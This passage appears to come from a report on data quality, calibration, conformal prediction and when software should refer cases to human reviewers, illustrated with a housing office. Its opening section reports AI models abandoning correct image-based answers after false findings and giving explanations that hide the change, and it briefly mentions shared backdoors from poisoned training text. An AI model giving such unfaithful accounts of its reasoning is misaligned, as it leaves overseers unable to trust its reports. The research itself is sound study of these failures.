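The radiologist's finding also arrived in a different format, and the model could not avoid seeing it, so these results don't show that the models gave more weight to the word "radiologist" than to a machine. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only eight of its 15 cases and abandoned the correct answer in three of those eight. The researchers had planned to use 251 questions but stopped at 20, so the percentages are rough.

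Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false. This suggests that it largely ignored the tool, so its resistance may not reflect good judgement. It was also the least accurate of the four models without help, at 72%, while Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate, at 90%.

Telling the models to check automated findings against the image reduced the rate of abandoned answers from 83% to 50% for Haiku 4.5, from 43% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20% to zero for Sonnet 5. It made no difference for Opus 5. With so few cases, none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

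The models' explanations did not show that their answers had changed. They almost never mentioned a conflict with the new finding, and usually cited the image as the reason for the wrong answer. In one case, Opus 5 first described the diaphragm as normally curved. After reading the radiologist's supposed finding, it reported that the curve was lost.

### Using one model to check another's data

Developers sometimes use a second AI model to check the data or conclusions of a first. These experiments suggest that the second model may add little protection if it receives the first model's reassurance along with the data, much as people can rely too heavily on automated advice. A claim that a record "has passed validation" is among those that most need checking. The design with the best evidence so far tests each claim against the original data, then reaches a verdict in a separate step that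 takes the rejected claims into account.

Asking the second model to answer before it sees the first model's conclusion helps but is not enough, because the imaging models had already given correct answers and still changed them. The software around the model can store the initial answer and refer the case to a person if the answer later changes, instead of leaving the model to resolve the conflict. It should not rely on the model's explanation to show that a conflict occurred.

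Before relying on a checker, an operator can test it with planted errors of both kinds. A test that used only false alarms would have made deepseek-chat look good at catching errors. The test also needs true findings, since a checker that ignores all evidence will resist every false claim. Two models trained on the same poisoned text may share a backdoor, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

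## Reporting uncertainty about the data as well as the prediction

Some doubt about the records remains even after an operator has checked them, and the person who acts on an output needs to know about it. Many systems print a probability beside each output, such as "98% confident". Like the plate reader's score, that figure does not show whether the inputs are right.

Suppose the housing office's software looks up a family's children in the birth register, but the query fails and the software stores a zero. The family has two adults and four children in a flat of 45 m². The record now shows two people with 22.5 m² each, so the model gives a 98% probability that they are not overcrowded. With the true figure of 7.5 m² per person, it would give a 96% probability that they are overcrowded. The model works as designed, but it cannot lower its confidence because the software stores the same zero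 for a failed query as for a family with no children.

### Calibration, accuracy and data quality

A model has good *calibration* if a share *p* of the cases it gives a probability *p* turn out true. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. If 12% of families are overcrowded, a model that gives every family a 12% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which families are overcrowded. A model that is right 90% of the time but gives every answer a 99% probability is more useful, but overconfident. Data quality is a property of the records, and either model could be using bad records.

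To measure calibration, an evaluator groups cases by the model's confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. If 600 answers at 90% confidence are right 80% of the time, and 400 answers at 70% confidence are right 65% of the time, the gaps are ten and five points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group, which is eight points in this example.

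Calibration can account for some data error. If the office compares the model's outputs with the results of home visits, and the records in that sample contain the usual share of mistakes, the measured probabilities already include the average effect of wrong records. But that average suits few of these families, because about 30% of records not updated for three years are wrong, against about 1% of the rest. Suppose the "98% confident" on the screen is accurate whenever the record is right. For a family with an old record, the chance that the output is right is between 69% (0.70 × 98%), if every wrong record leads to a wrong output, and 99%, if none does. For a family with a newer record, it is between 97% and 98%.

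Wrong labels distort measurements of a model's accuracy and calibration. If a model is right 90% of the time and a random tenth of the labels used to check it are wrong, it will seem to be right only about 81% of the time, so a correct confidence of 90% will look too high. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, measured the effect of wrong labels on temperature scaling, a common adjustment that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor. One model for classifying skin lesions had a calibration error of 1.7 points before any adjustment. Adjusting it on clean labels reduced the error to 0.6 points, but adjusting it on labels with 20% random noise raised the error to 16.5 points. A version that accounted for the known noise rate reduced the error to 1.4 points. The same 20% noise in the training labels had much less effect, lowering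 accuracy on these images by only about one point.

### How conformal prediction works

A system can express uncertainty as a probability or as a *prediction set*, a set of possible answers built to contain the true one at a stated rate. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, builds such sets from any model's output. Suppose the housing office assigns families to ten types of flat, A to J, and wants sets that contain the right type 90% of the time.

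1. *Calibration cases.* Staff visit 99 randomly chosen families, none of whom the model has learned from, and establish the right type of flat for each.
2. *Scores.* For each family, the program subtracts the probability that the model gave to the right type from 1. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. *Threshold.* The program sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1) × 90%, rounded up. With 99 families that is the 90th, which here happens to be 0.80.
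4. *Prediction set.* For a new family, the program includes every type whose score would be 0.80 or less, meaning every type with a probability of at least 20%.

| Model's probabilities | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| A 95%, all others below 5% | A |
| A 50%, B 30%, C 12%, all others below 5% | A, B |
| A 30%, B 25%, C 22%, all others below 10% | A, B, C |

The method works because the new family comes from the same population as the 99. Its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it falls among the lowest 90. If the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, the sets grow larger but still contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. With 99 calibration cases and no tied scores, the rate exceeds 90% by at most one percentage point on average, according to a bound that Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025) cite in *Efficient Conformal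 Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*.

The 90% is an average over all families and does not guarantee 90% coverage for any particular family. Overall coverage would be 90% if the sets contained the right type for 95% of 900 families with complete records but only 45% of 100 families with incomplete records. A set with a single answer does not carry a stronger guarantee, since many of the errors may be cases where the model was confident but wrong. The rate also depends on which 99 families staff happened to visit, and would typically be about three percentage points above or below 90%.

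The guarantee also does not limit what else the set contains. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical cell images with the sets of labels that several experts had given. The prediction sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) point out the same weakness in sets of recommended treatments. A set counts as a success if it contains at least one of the best treatments, even if the others would leave the patient worse off.

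### Wrong labels in the calibration cases

Home visits are expensive, so the office might calibrate on past caseworkers' decisions instead, some of which are wrong. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya, 2025) shows how to correct for these errors when they are uniform, meaning that each true label has probability *e* of being replaced with one drawn at random from all the possible labels.

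Let *F*(*q*) be the share of cases whose label has a score of *q* or less. This is also the share whose prediction set would contain the label if the threshold were *q*. The recorded labels are a mixture of true labels and random ones, so

*F*_noisy = (1 − *e*)*F*_clean + *eF*_random

and solving for the quantity the office wants gives

*F*_clean = (*F*_noisy − *eF*_random) / (1 − *e*).

The office can measure *F*_noisy from its recorded labels. It does not need labels for *F*_random, because the chance that a set contains a random label is the average set size divided by the number of possible labels. It then tries different thresholds until *F*_clean reaches 90%. With ten types of flat and *e* = 20%, the results might look like this.

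| Threshold | Recorded labels inside the set | Average size of set | Estimated share of true labels inside the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 72% | 1.6 | 86% |
| 0.80 | 76% | 2.0 | 90% |
| 0.90 | 83% | 3.5 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 6.0 | 97.5% |

In the second row, for example, (0.76 − 0.2 × 0.20) / 0.8 = 0.90. An office that ignored the noise would choose 0.95, the threshold at which 90% of the recorded labels fall inside the set. Its sets would contain six types of flat on average when two would be enough.

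This correction is itself uncertain. To guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the paper's formula adds a safety margin of about seven points with 1,000 noisy labels and two points with 10,000, although its experiments reached the target without any margin. Uniform noise is rare in ordinary records. It occurs mainly where someone has added it to protect privacy, and then *e* is usually known. For other patterns of error, the method can use a full transition matrix, on the usual condition that the chance of an error depends only on the true label.

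Random errors generally make the sets too large, because the model usually gives a random label a low probability. This raises the scores and therefore the threshold. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated on photographs labelled by one person, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 people on roughly 5% of them. Sets built for 90% coverage contained the majority's label about 93% of the time. They conclude that operators can usually ignore label noise. Whether that is good advice depends on how much harm larger sets do, which tends to grow with the number of possible answers.

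Systematic errors can also make the sets too small, which is more dangerous. In simulations by Einbinder and colleagues, coverage fell below 90% when the errors turned the rarest class into the most common one, as when doctors mark an unusual scan as normal. Suppose caseworkers often recorded families who needed a rare wheelchair-accessible flat as needing a standard one. The model gives the standard flat a high probability, so these families get low scores and its predictions for them appear correct. The threshold falls, and new families' sets leave out the accessible flat. A crude protection works whether the errors make the sets too large or too small. If at most 5% of labels are wrong, sets that contain the recorded label 95% of the time must contain the true one at least 90% of the time. With 20% of labels wrong, the office would have to aim for 110% to guarantee the same coverage, which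 is impossible.

When the answer is a number, the prediction set is an interval. Cohen and colleagues predicted people's ages from chest X-rays after adding random errors to the calibration ages. The errors' standard deviation was one-fifth that of the ages.

| Calibration method | Average width of interval (standard deviations of age) | Coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| True ages | 0.58 | 90.0% |
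| Noisy ages, no correction | 0.95 | 96.1% |
| Corrected, noise assumed correctly | 0.67 | 90.6% |
| Corrected, noise assumed to be a quarter too large | 0.60 | 88.5% |

The last row shows that overestimating the noise is the mistake to avoid, because the operator will then correct too much and miss its target. Underestimating the noise makes the intervals wider than necessary.

### Missing inputs, new sites and faulty feedback

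Families with gaps in their records may be harder to predict than others, so a single threshold can work badly for them. Filling in the gaps preserves coverage on average, but *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that it does not guarantee coverage for each pattern of missing fields. The paper's method fills the gaps in the calibration cases, then blanks out the fields that the new case lacks, so that they all have the same fields missing. Because the filled-in values are imperfect, it also gives more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble real ones with that pattern. How well the method works depends on how accurately those weights are estimated.

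A simpler approach is to set one threshold for cases that have a measurement and another for cases that lack it. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this on predictions of death in intensive care, using 106,488 records from 82 US hospitals and a second dataset from one hospital. They measured how far coverage was from 90% in the worse-served group. For one of the models on the 82-hospital data, separate thresholds reduced this gap from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points, but grouping patients by predicted risk reduced it further, to 1.4.

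The improvement shrank when the researchers examined each hospital separately, and it reversed for one of the three models. Pooled figures can hide such failures. For example, if two hospitals of equal size have 85% and 95% coverage, their pooled coverage is 90%. As with error rates, an operator installing a system at a new site needs calibration cases from that site.

Some systems keep adjusting the threshold as results arrive. A system that aims for 90% of its sets to contain the true answer might raise the threshold by 0.009 each time a set misses the answer and lower it by 0.001 each time a set contains it. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies what happens when the reports of hits and misses are unreliable.

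The direction of the false reports matters most. If the office hears of a mistake only when a family complains, and half of the affected families never do, the program will settle at a reported miss rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%, so the office will record 90% coverage when it is really 80%. Random false reports raise coverage instead, because hits are far more common than misses, and so more hits are reported as misses than the reverse. If 5% of all reports are wrong, coverage rises to about 94%. At 10% or more, the program keeps receiving too many reported misses however large the sets are, and the threshold climbs until they contain every possible answer. Wang and colleagues propose a filter that catches this last failure, though it can't recover misses that nobody reported. Once a set contains every answer, a reported miss must be false, so the program ignores it and lowers the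 threshold.

### What a useful report shows

A report on the family with the failed query could look like this.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Model's output | Not overcrowded (98%, if the inputs are right) |
| Key input, source and age | Two people, from the family's application of March 2022 |
| Missing | Children: the birth register did not respond |
| Conflicting | School records list four children at this address |
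| Range under plausible corrections | Chance of overcrowding from 2% (two people) to 96% (six people) |
| Overall confidence | The data do not settle this case. Confirm the household size before deciding |

The software has to store "no response" as something other than zero, or the third row will be blank. Missing and conflicting data need separate rows because staff can fill a gap by finding the information, but to resolve a conflict they have to decide which source is right. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review, describes a similar distinction between absent and contradictory evidence, and suggests that clinicians may find it easier to interpret than the usual technical categories.

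The range comes from running the model on each plausible version of the record, as in the earlier tests of whether a decision stays the same under every correction. The range matters more than the 98% because it shows that the answer depends on one field, which someone could settle with a phone call.

The last row should explain what the uncertainty means. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* describes a prototype display for lung cancer in which the prediction set may contain both "will respond" and "will not respond". The paper interprets this as a sign that the measurements do not resolve the question, so the patient needs closer monitoring or further tests rather than a change of treatment. Without that explanation, a hurried doctor could take the result as bad news about the patient.

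Sometimes an operator has too few checked cases to state an error rate. Even if a system made no serious errors in its test, the operator would need 59 relevant cases to be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%, and 299 to be confident that it was below 1%. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a medical-imaging system that certifies a maximum rate of severe errors only if the data support it, and otherwise gives a description without a guarantee. The system could certify a 5% maximum for a COVID-19 dataset and a skin-lesion dataset, but could not certify 1% in any of its three settings. Each subgroup needs the same number of cases, so an operator may have enough overall but too few for some subgroups.

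### Whether showing uncertainty improves decisions

In June 2026 Qazi, Ali and colleagues published *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of an uncertainty display. They gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six written cases with diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the doctors could consult or ignore. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. This trial followed *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which tested how wrong advice affects such doctors' performance.

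Half of the design was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test questions. The other half was a rating of the individual recommendation, with a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

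- red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy
- orange if it was above that but below 100%
- green only if it was 100%.

The control group saw the same recommendations without either cue. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in graded the diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, *P* = 0.016).

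This is good evidence that a display can help, though the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. Every doctor in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure. The score measures the overall quality of reasoning, not how many wrong recommendations doctors rejected. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so warnings had unusually many chances to be useful.

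More importantly for a system with faulty records, the traffic light rated the recommendation, not the patient's data. The raters could detect reasoning that did not fit the case description, but if the description had contained another patient's blood test, all three could still have given a confident green rating. The trial did not test a display of missing, old or conflicting inputs like the one in the table above.

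Experiments with prediction sets have had mixed results. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, asked members of the public to name objects photographed from awkward angles, identify emotions in Reddit comments, or classify names in sentences from Wikipedia. Participants received no help, a model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set with about the same chance of containing the right answer. In all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given the top three answers, but prediction sets did not always make people faster than those without help. The researchers attribute the improvement in accuracy to the way a set's size signals uncertainty. The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, so part of the benefit may have come from having fewer wrong options to consider.

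Prediction sets may not help people with easy cases. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), people who saw prediction sets for easy pictures did no better than people who saw the model's top answer or a fixed number of answers, and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage for pictures unlike those the model was trained on, especially when the sets were small.

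Such results may arise partly because, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues, the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined, whereas decision theory specifies what to do with a calibrated probability. The set "A, B" is the same whether the model gives A a 79% chance and B 21%, or 51% and 49%. A housing officer who knows that wrongly refusing a family is three times as bad as wrongly approving one can decide using the probabilities, but not from the set alone.

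Prediction sets can also widen differences between groups. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) measured how much the sets improved people's accuracy on cases from different groups, and found uneven improvement in two of three tasks. In one comparison, the improvement was smaller for cases in the "older" and "unknown" age groups, on which the model was less accurate. Setting a separate threshold for each group, to give all groups equal coverage, made these differences larger and introduced one in the third task, where ordinary sets had caused none. On cases from some of the disadvantaged groups, people became less accurate than they had been with no help.

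A likely explanation is that a group the model handles badly needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets are less useful to the person reading them. In the housing office, that group could be families with old or incomplete records. Separate thresholds would give their caseworkers longer lists without supplying any of the missing facts. An office testing a display should therefore check the coverage of the sets and compare the accuracy of staff decisions for those families with and without the display.

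## When a system should refer a case to a person

The housing office's staff cannot read a report on uncertainty for each of 10,000 households, so the software needs a rule for which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a reviewer.

### Abstention, selective prediction and learning to defer

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys methods for deciding when a system should refer a case to a person, which go by several overlapping names.

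- *Abstention* means that a system gives no answer. It becomes a referral only if a person then receives the case.
- *Selective prediction* is a way of deciding when to abstain. The system answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. The share of cases it answers is its *coverage*. An operator can fix an acceptable error rate and seek the highest coverage, or fix the coverage and seek the lowest error rate.
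- *Learning to defer* also considers who would decide instead. The system refers a case if the reviewer is likely to do better on it than the model.

A selective predictor can appear to perform very well on the cases it answers while the rest wait with no one assigned to review them. Ruggieri and Pugnana note that people whose cases a system declines may get a late decision or none at all.

### The cost rule

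The right threshold depends on what mistakes and reviews cost, an approach that goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Let *q* be the model's chance of error on a case, *h* the reviewer's chance of error, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review. An automatic decision has an expected cost of *qL*, and a referral has an expected cost of *c* + *hL*. The system should therefore refer the case when

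*qL* > *c* + *hL*, or *q* > *c*/*L* + *h*.

If a wrong decision costs $100, a review costs $10 and reviewers err 4% of the time, a referral costs $10 + $4 = $14 on average. The system should refer any case in which the model's chance of error exceeds 14%.

| Loss from a wrong decision | Cost of a review | Reviewer's chance of error | Refer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4% | 14% |
| 500 | 10 | 4% | 6% |
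| 100 | 30 | 4% | 34% |
| 100 | 10 | 12% | 22% |

Even if reviews were free, the office should not refer a case in which the model has a 3% chance of error, because the reviewer would be more likely than the model to decide it wrongly. The formula is the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, with *q* − *h* as the reduction in the chance of a wrong decision. Any harm from delay adds to *c*.

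In practice *c* varies, since one review may take a phone call and another a home visit. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) allows for this by adding a case-specific penalty to the reviewer's error.

### Triggers that look at the data

The cost rule needs a calibrated value of *q*, but the model calculates *q* from the record. For the family whose birth register query failed, the model's confidence was 98%, so *q* was 2% and the rule would not have referred the case, even though the decision was wrong. A stricter threshold would hardly help, because to catch this family the office would have to refer every case with an estimated chance of error of 2% or more, including a great many with sound records.

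A second kind of trigger ignores the model's confidence and examines the data.

| Trigger | Example in the housing office | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Old record | Nobody has confirmed the household's size for three years | A current phone number |
| Missing key field | The birth register did not respond | Another source for the number of children |
| Sources in conflict | The application lists two people, but school records list four children | Both entries, with their dates |
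| Input unlike the training data | A household of 14, when the largest in the training data had nine | The rules for unusual households |

Researchers call the last of these *novelty rejection*. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes it from *ambiguity rejection*, which covers cases where the right answer is unclear even though the model has seen many like them. Low confidence is a reasonable sign of ambiguity, but a model can be highly confident about a case unlike any it was trained on. Ruggieri and Pugnana give the example of a medical system that makes no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data.

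Suppose a family's record is complete, ordinary and free of conflicts, but nobody has updated it for almost four years. The model gives a 97% probability that the family is not overcrowded. Its 3% chance of error is far below 14%, so the case passes the confidence test. It fails the data test, because about 30% of records that old are wrong. If half of the wrong records would change the answer, the real chance of error is

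0.70 × 3% + 0.30 × 50% = 17%,

and the office should refer the case. With a recently updated record, of which only 1% are wrong, the same calculation gives 3.5%, and the software can decide.

An old record does not always justify a review. If only a fifth of the wrong records would change the decision, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about 8%. The office can also skip review when no plausible correction would change the decision, which keeps data triggers from sending reviewers too many cases.

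The calculation assumes that reviewers still make errors in only 4% of these cases. A reviewer who sees only the same four-year-old form will probably repeat the software's mistake, so the referral should identify the doubtful field and offer a way to check it.

Automated systems often record evidence of a conflict without acting on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. This supports a fixed rule that stops the process when sources disagree. But the study covered only failures, so it does not show how often such a rule would interrupt a run that was going well.

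### Using the reviewer's strengths

The cost rule above uses a single reviewer error rate for all cases, but a housing officer may be excellent at judging disability needs and poor at adding up irregular incomes. A method called learning to defer estimates the reviewer's error rate, *h*, separately for each case. With a review cost of 10 and a loss of 100 per error, the system should refer a case only when the reviewer's chance of error is at least ten percentage points lower than the model's.

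| Kind of case | Model's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Fixed 14% threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard application | 5% | 3% | Software decides | Software decides |
| Irregular income | 18% | 15% | Refer | Software decides |
| Disability needs | 13% | 1% | Software decides | Refer |

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train a model and its referral rule together, using samples of an expert's decisions. Joint training can work better than adding a rule to a finished model, because training can focus on the cases the model will decide itself.

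The method requires cases for which the office has the model's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer. Most offices have few of these. Estimating error rates for 20 reviewers on five kinds of case would take 10,000 checked decisions, assuming 100 for each reviewer on each kind of case. An office with less data can pool its reviewers' decisions, but then it can't measure how the reviewers differ.

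A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how a reviewer's accuracy varies over a session. They tested it on sorting pictures, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real people. It was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer. The gains were similar when they replayed the real people's answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

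A system that tracks reviewers' accuracy can measure it only on the cases it refers, and only if someone later establishes the correct answer. If it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it cannot detect when that reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest referring a few extra cases to find out. They also warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor staff, and recommend using them only for referral decisions.

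### Workload as part of the design

Suppose the 14% rule selects 2,000 cases a year, but the reviewers have time for only 1,200. The office should rank the cases by how much a review would reduce the expected loss, (*q* − *h*)*L*, and refer the top 1,200. If reviewing the last of these reduces the expected loss by 18, any other case must offer at least that much to displace it, so the threshold rises from 14% to 22%. The office can then estimate the losses from wrong decisions caused by the shortage, and whether hiring another reviewer would cost less.

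In New Zealand, a government agency took on more reviews than its staff could handle. Since March 2026 the law has required the Ministry of Social Development to check at least once every 52 weeks whether people on certain benefits still qualify. According to the bill's explanatory note, automated decision making would handle parts of the reviews and free up frontline staff. In August the ministry confirmed that it had wrongly suspended some payments because staff could not keep up with the paperwork, according to NEWS WIRE's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some* (2026). A later review found payment errors of $2.5m, according to Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*, though that total may include a separate mistake over winter energy payments.

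A referral system needs a default for cases still waiting for review. Where wrongly stopping a payment would do more harm than overpaying for a few weeks, the default should be to keep paying.

Heavy workloads can also make reviews worse. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) treats each referral as a choice that affects later ones. Its simulated reviewer improves while warming up, then tires as cases accumulate. The system counts referrals and learns when to save the reviewer's attention for harder cases, within upper and lower limits on the total. In tests on four sets of images, it was more accurate than earlier methods at the same level of coverage. However, no real reviewers took part, and the simulated reviewer recovered only overnight.

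### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, measured how much human review different AI systems need to reach the same accuracy target. The systems answered audit questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose the thresholds on 375 cases and tested them on another 375. A system passed if the results showed, with 95% confidence, that it and its reviewers together would be right at least 76% of the time.

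If *k* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is their accuracy and *r* is the reviewers' accuracy, the overall accuracy is

*ka* + (1 − *k*)*r*.

Nobody actually reviewed the cases. The researchers assumed that *r* was 90%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of the answers not reviewed | 78% | 84% |
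| Overall accuracy | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would meet the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems were 0.3 points apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference in review to the quality of the confidence scores. Sonnet 5 was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.4.

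Comparing systems at a single target can mislead, because some use only a few confidence values and therefore have few possible thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and better confidence scores, yet it needed human review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold far overshot the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

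### Food-assistance payments

Confidence scores and data checks can also be used together. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) simulated this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income US households buy food. From October 2027, states whose overpayments and underpayments reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's costs. The study used government audit data to compare ways of choosing what staff should check before a payment goes out. It focused on the 27 jurisdictions (states and Washington, D.C.) whose error rates started at or above 6%.

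| Design | What reviewers check | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags alone | Specific discrepancies that a language model points out | 19 |
| Ordinary review | Chosen parts of the cases with the highest predicted risk | 25 |
| Both | All flags, then cases without flags | 26 |

Where both methods worked, ordinary review alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination of AI and ordinary review. This result depends on assumptions, since no AI read any real files. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that reviewers would correct 80% of those, spending five minutes on each flag. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that an ordinary check of one part of a case would take ten minutes and have a 50% chance of correcting any error there.

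The AI could detect only errors that leave a trace in the file, such as a wage that differs from the payslip. If an applicant never mentions a second job, no document contradicts the form. Suppose $60 of every $100 in errors leaves a trace. Flags would then lead to corrections of at most 60 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about $38, while ordinary review of everything would correct $50. Better detection would help only with the $60. In the simulation, flags alone brought 19 jurisdictions below 6%, and perfect detection of traceable errors raised that number to just 21. It rose to 27 when Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI also had the outside information needed to spot unreported income.

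The simulation may overstate how well ordinary review works, because it assumes that a successful check also corrects errors that leave no trace. A reviewer who reads the same file as the AI is unlikely to discover an undisclosed job without contacting an employer or consulting another database. In the combined design, reviewers stop looking once they have dealt with a case's flags, so they can miss a hidden error in a case that also has an obvious one. Letting them search the unflagged parts of those cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, but usually at a higher cost.

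### Who waits

Chohlas-Wood warns that reviews could slow approvals and lead to burdensome requests for documents, but the food-assistance study did not measure delay. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has some evidence on delay. It uses a model to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the median delay was one day longer for requests that staff reviewed and then approved than for those approved automatically.

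That figure is reassuring about the typical referral, but it does not show how long the slowest cases took or which groups the model referred most often. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP argues that some differences are to be expected because fraud risk is not evenly distributed. The IMA (2026), a UK body that monitors citizens' rights, saw confidential data and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. As with race in the hospital software, results can still differ by group when a characteristic is left out of the inputs. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP has promised to retrain the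 model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

Data triggers can create similar differences. Families who move frequently are more likely to have out-of-date addresses, and people who have changed their names are more likely to have conflicting records. Suppose the housing office refers 5% of eligible families in one group and 15% in another, and each referral takes ten days. The referrals don't change the median wait in either group, but eligible families in the second group are three times as likely to be delayed. The office should therefore compare how often it refers eligible families in each group, and how long the slowest referrals take.

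Forcing the referral rates to be equal could cause more wrong automatic decisions for the group with poorer records. The office can reduce the burden without that risk by checking a second database before referring a case to a person, and by letting families keep their place on the waiting list during a review.

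## Whether reviewers notice wrong outputs

Referring a case prevents a wrong decision only if the reviewer notices that the output is wrong and changes it. The cost rule was based on an assumed reviewer error rate of 4%. The actual rate may be much higher when reviewers see the system's answer first, because it can sway their judgement.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* means following an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The first is an error of *commission*. For example, a housing officer refuses a family because the software classified its home as large enough, although school records in the same file list four children. The second is an error of *omission*, as when the software fails to flag a doubtful household size and the officer passes the file without reading it. Neither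 term covers a reviewer who could not have found the mistake.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject an automated output that is more reliable than one's own judgement, often after seeing the system make a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

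### Review as signal detection

Signal detection theory measures separately how well people can tell two kinds of case apart and how readily they act on a suspicion. Applied to review, it starts from the share of wrong outputs and the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides.

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes/no decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and catches 60% of the wrong ones, but also overturns 10% of the right ones.

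| | Software wrong | Software right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Reviewer agrees | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

After the review, 115 decisions are wrong, up from 50. These are the 20 errors the reviewer missed and the 95 correct outputs the reviewer overrode. Only 24% of the overrides were right, although the reviewer appears diligent, having overridden one output in eight and caught most of the mistakes.

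If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *u* the share of wrong outputs caught and *f* the share of right outputs overturned, review reduces the number of errors only when

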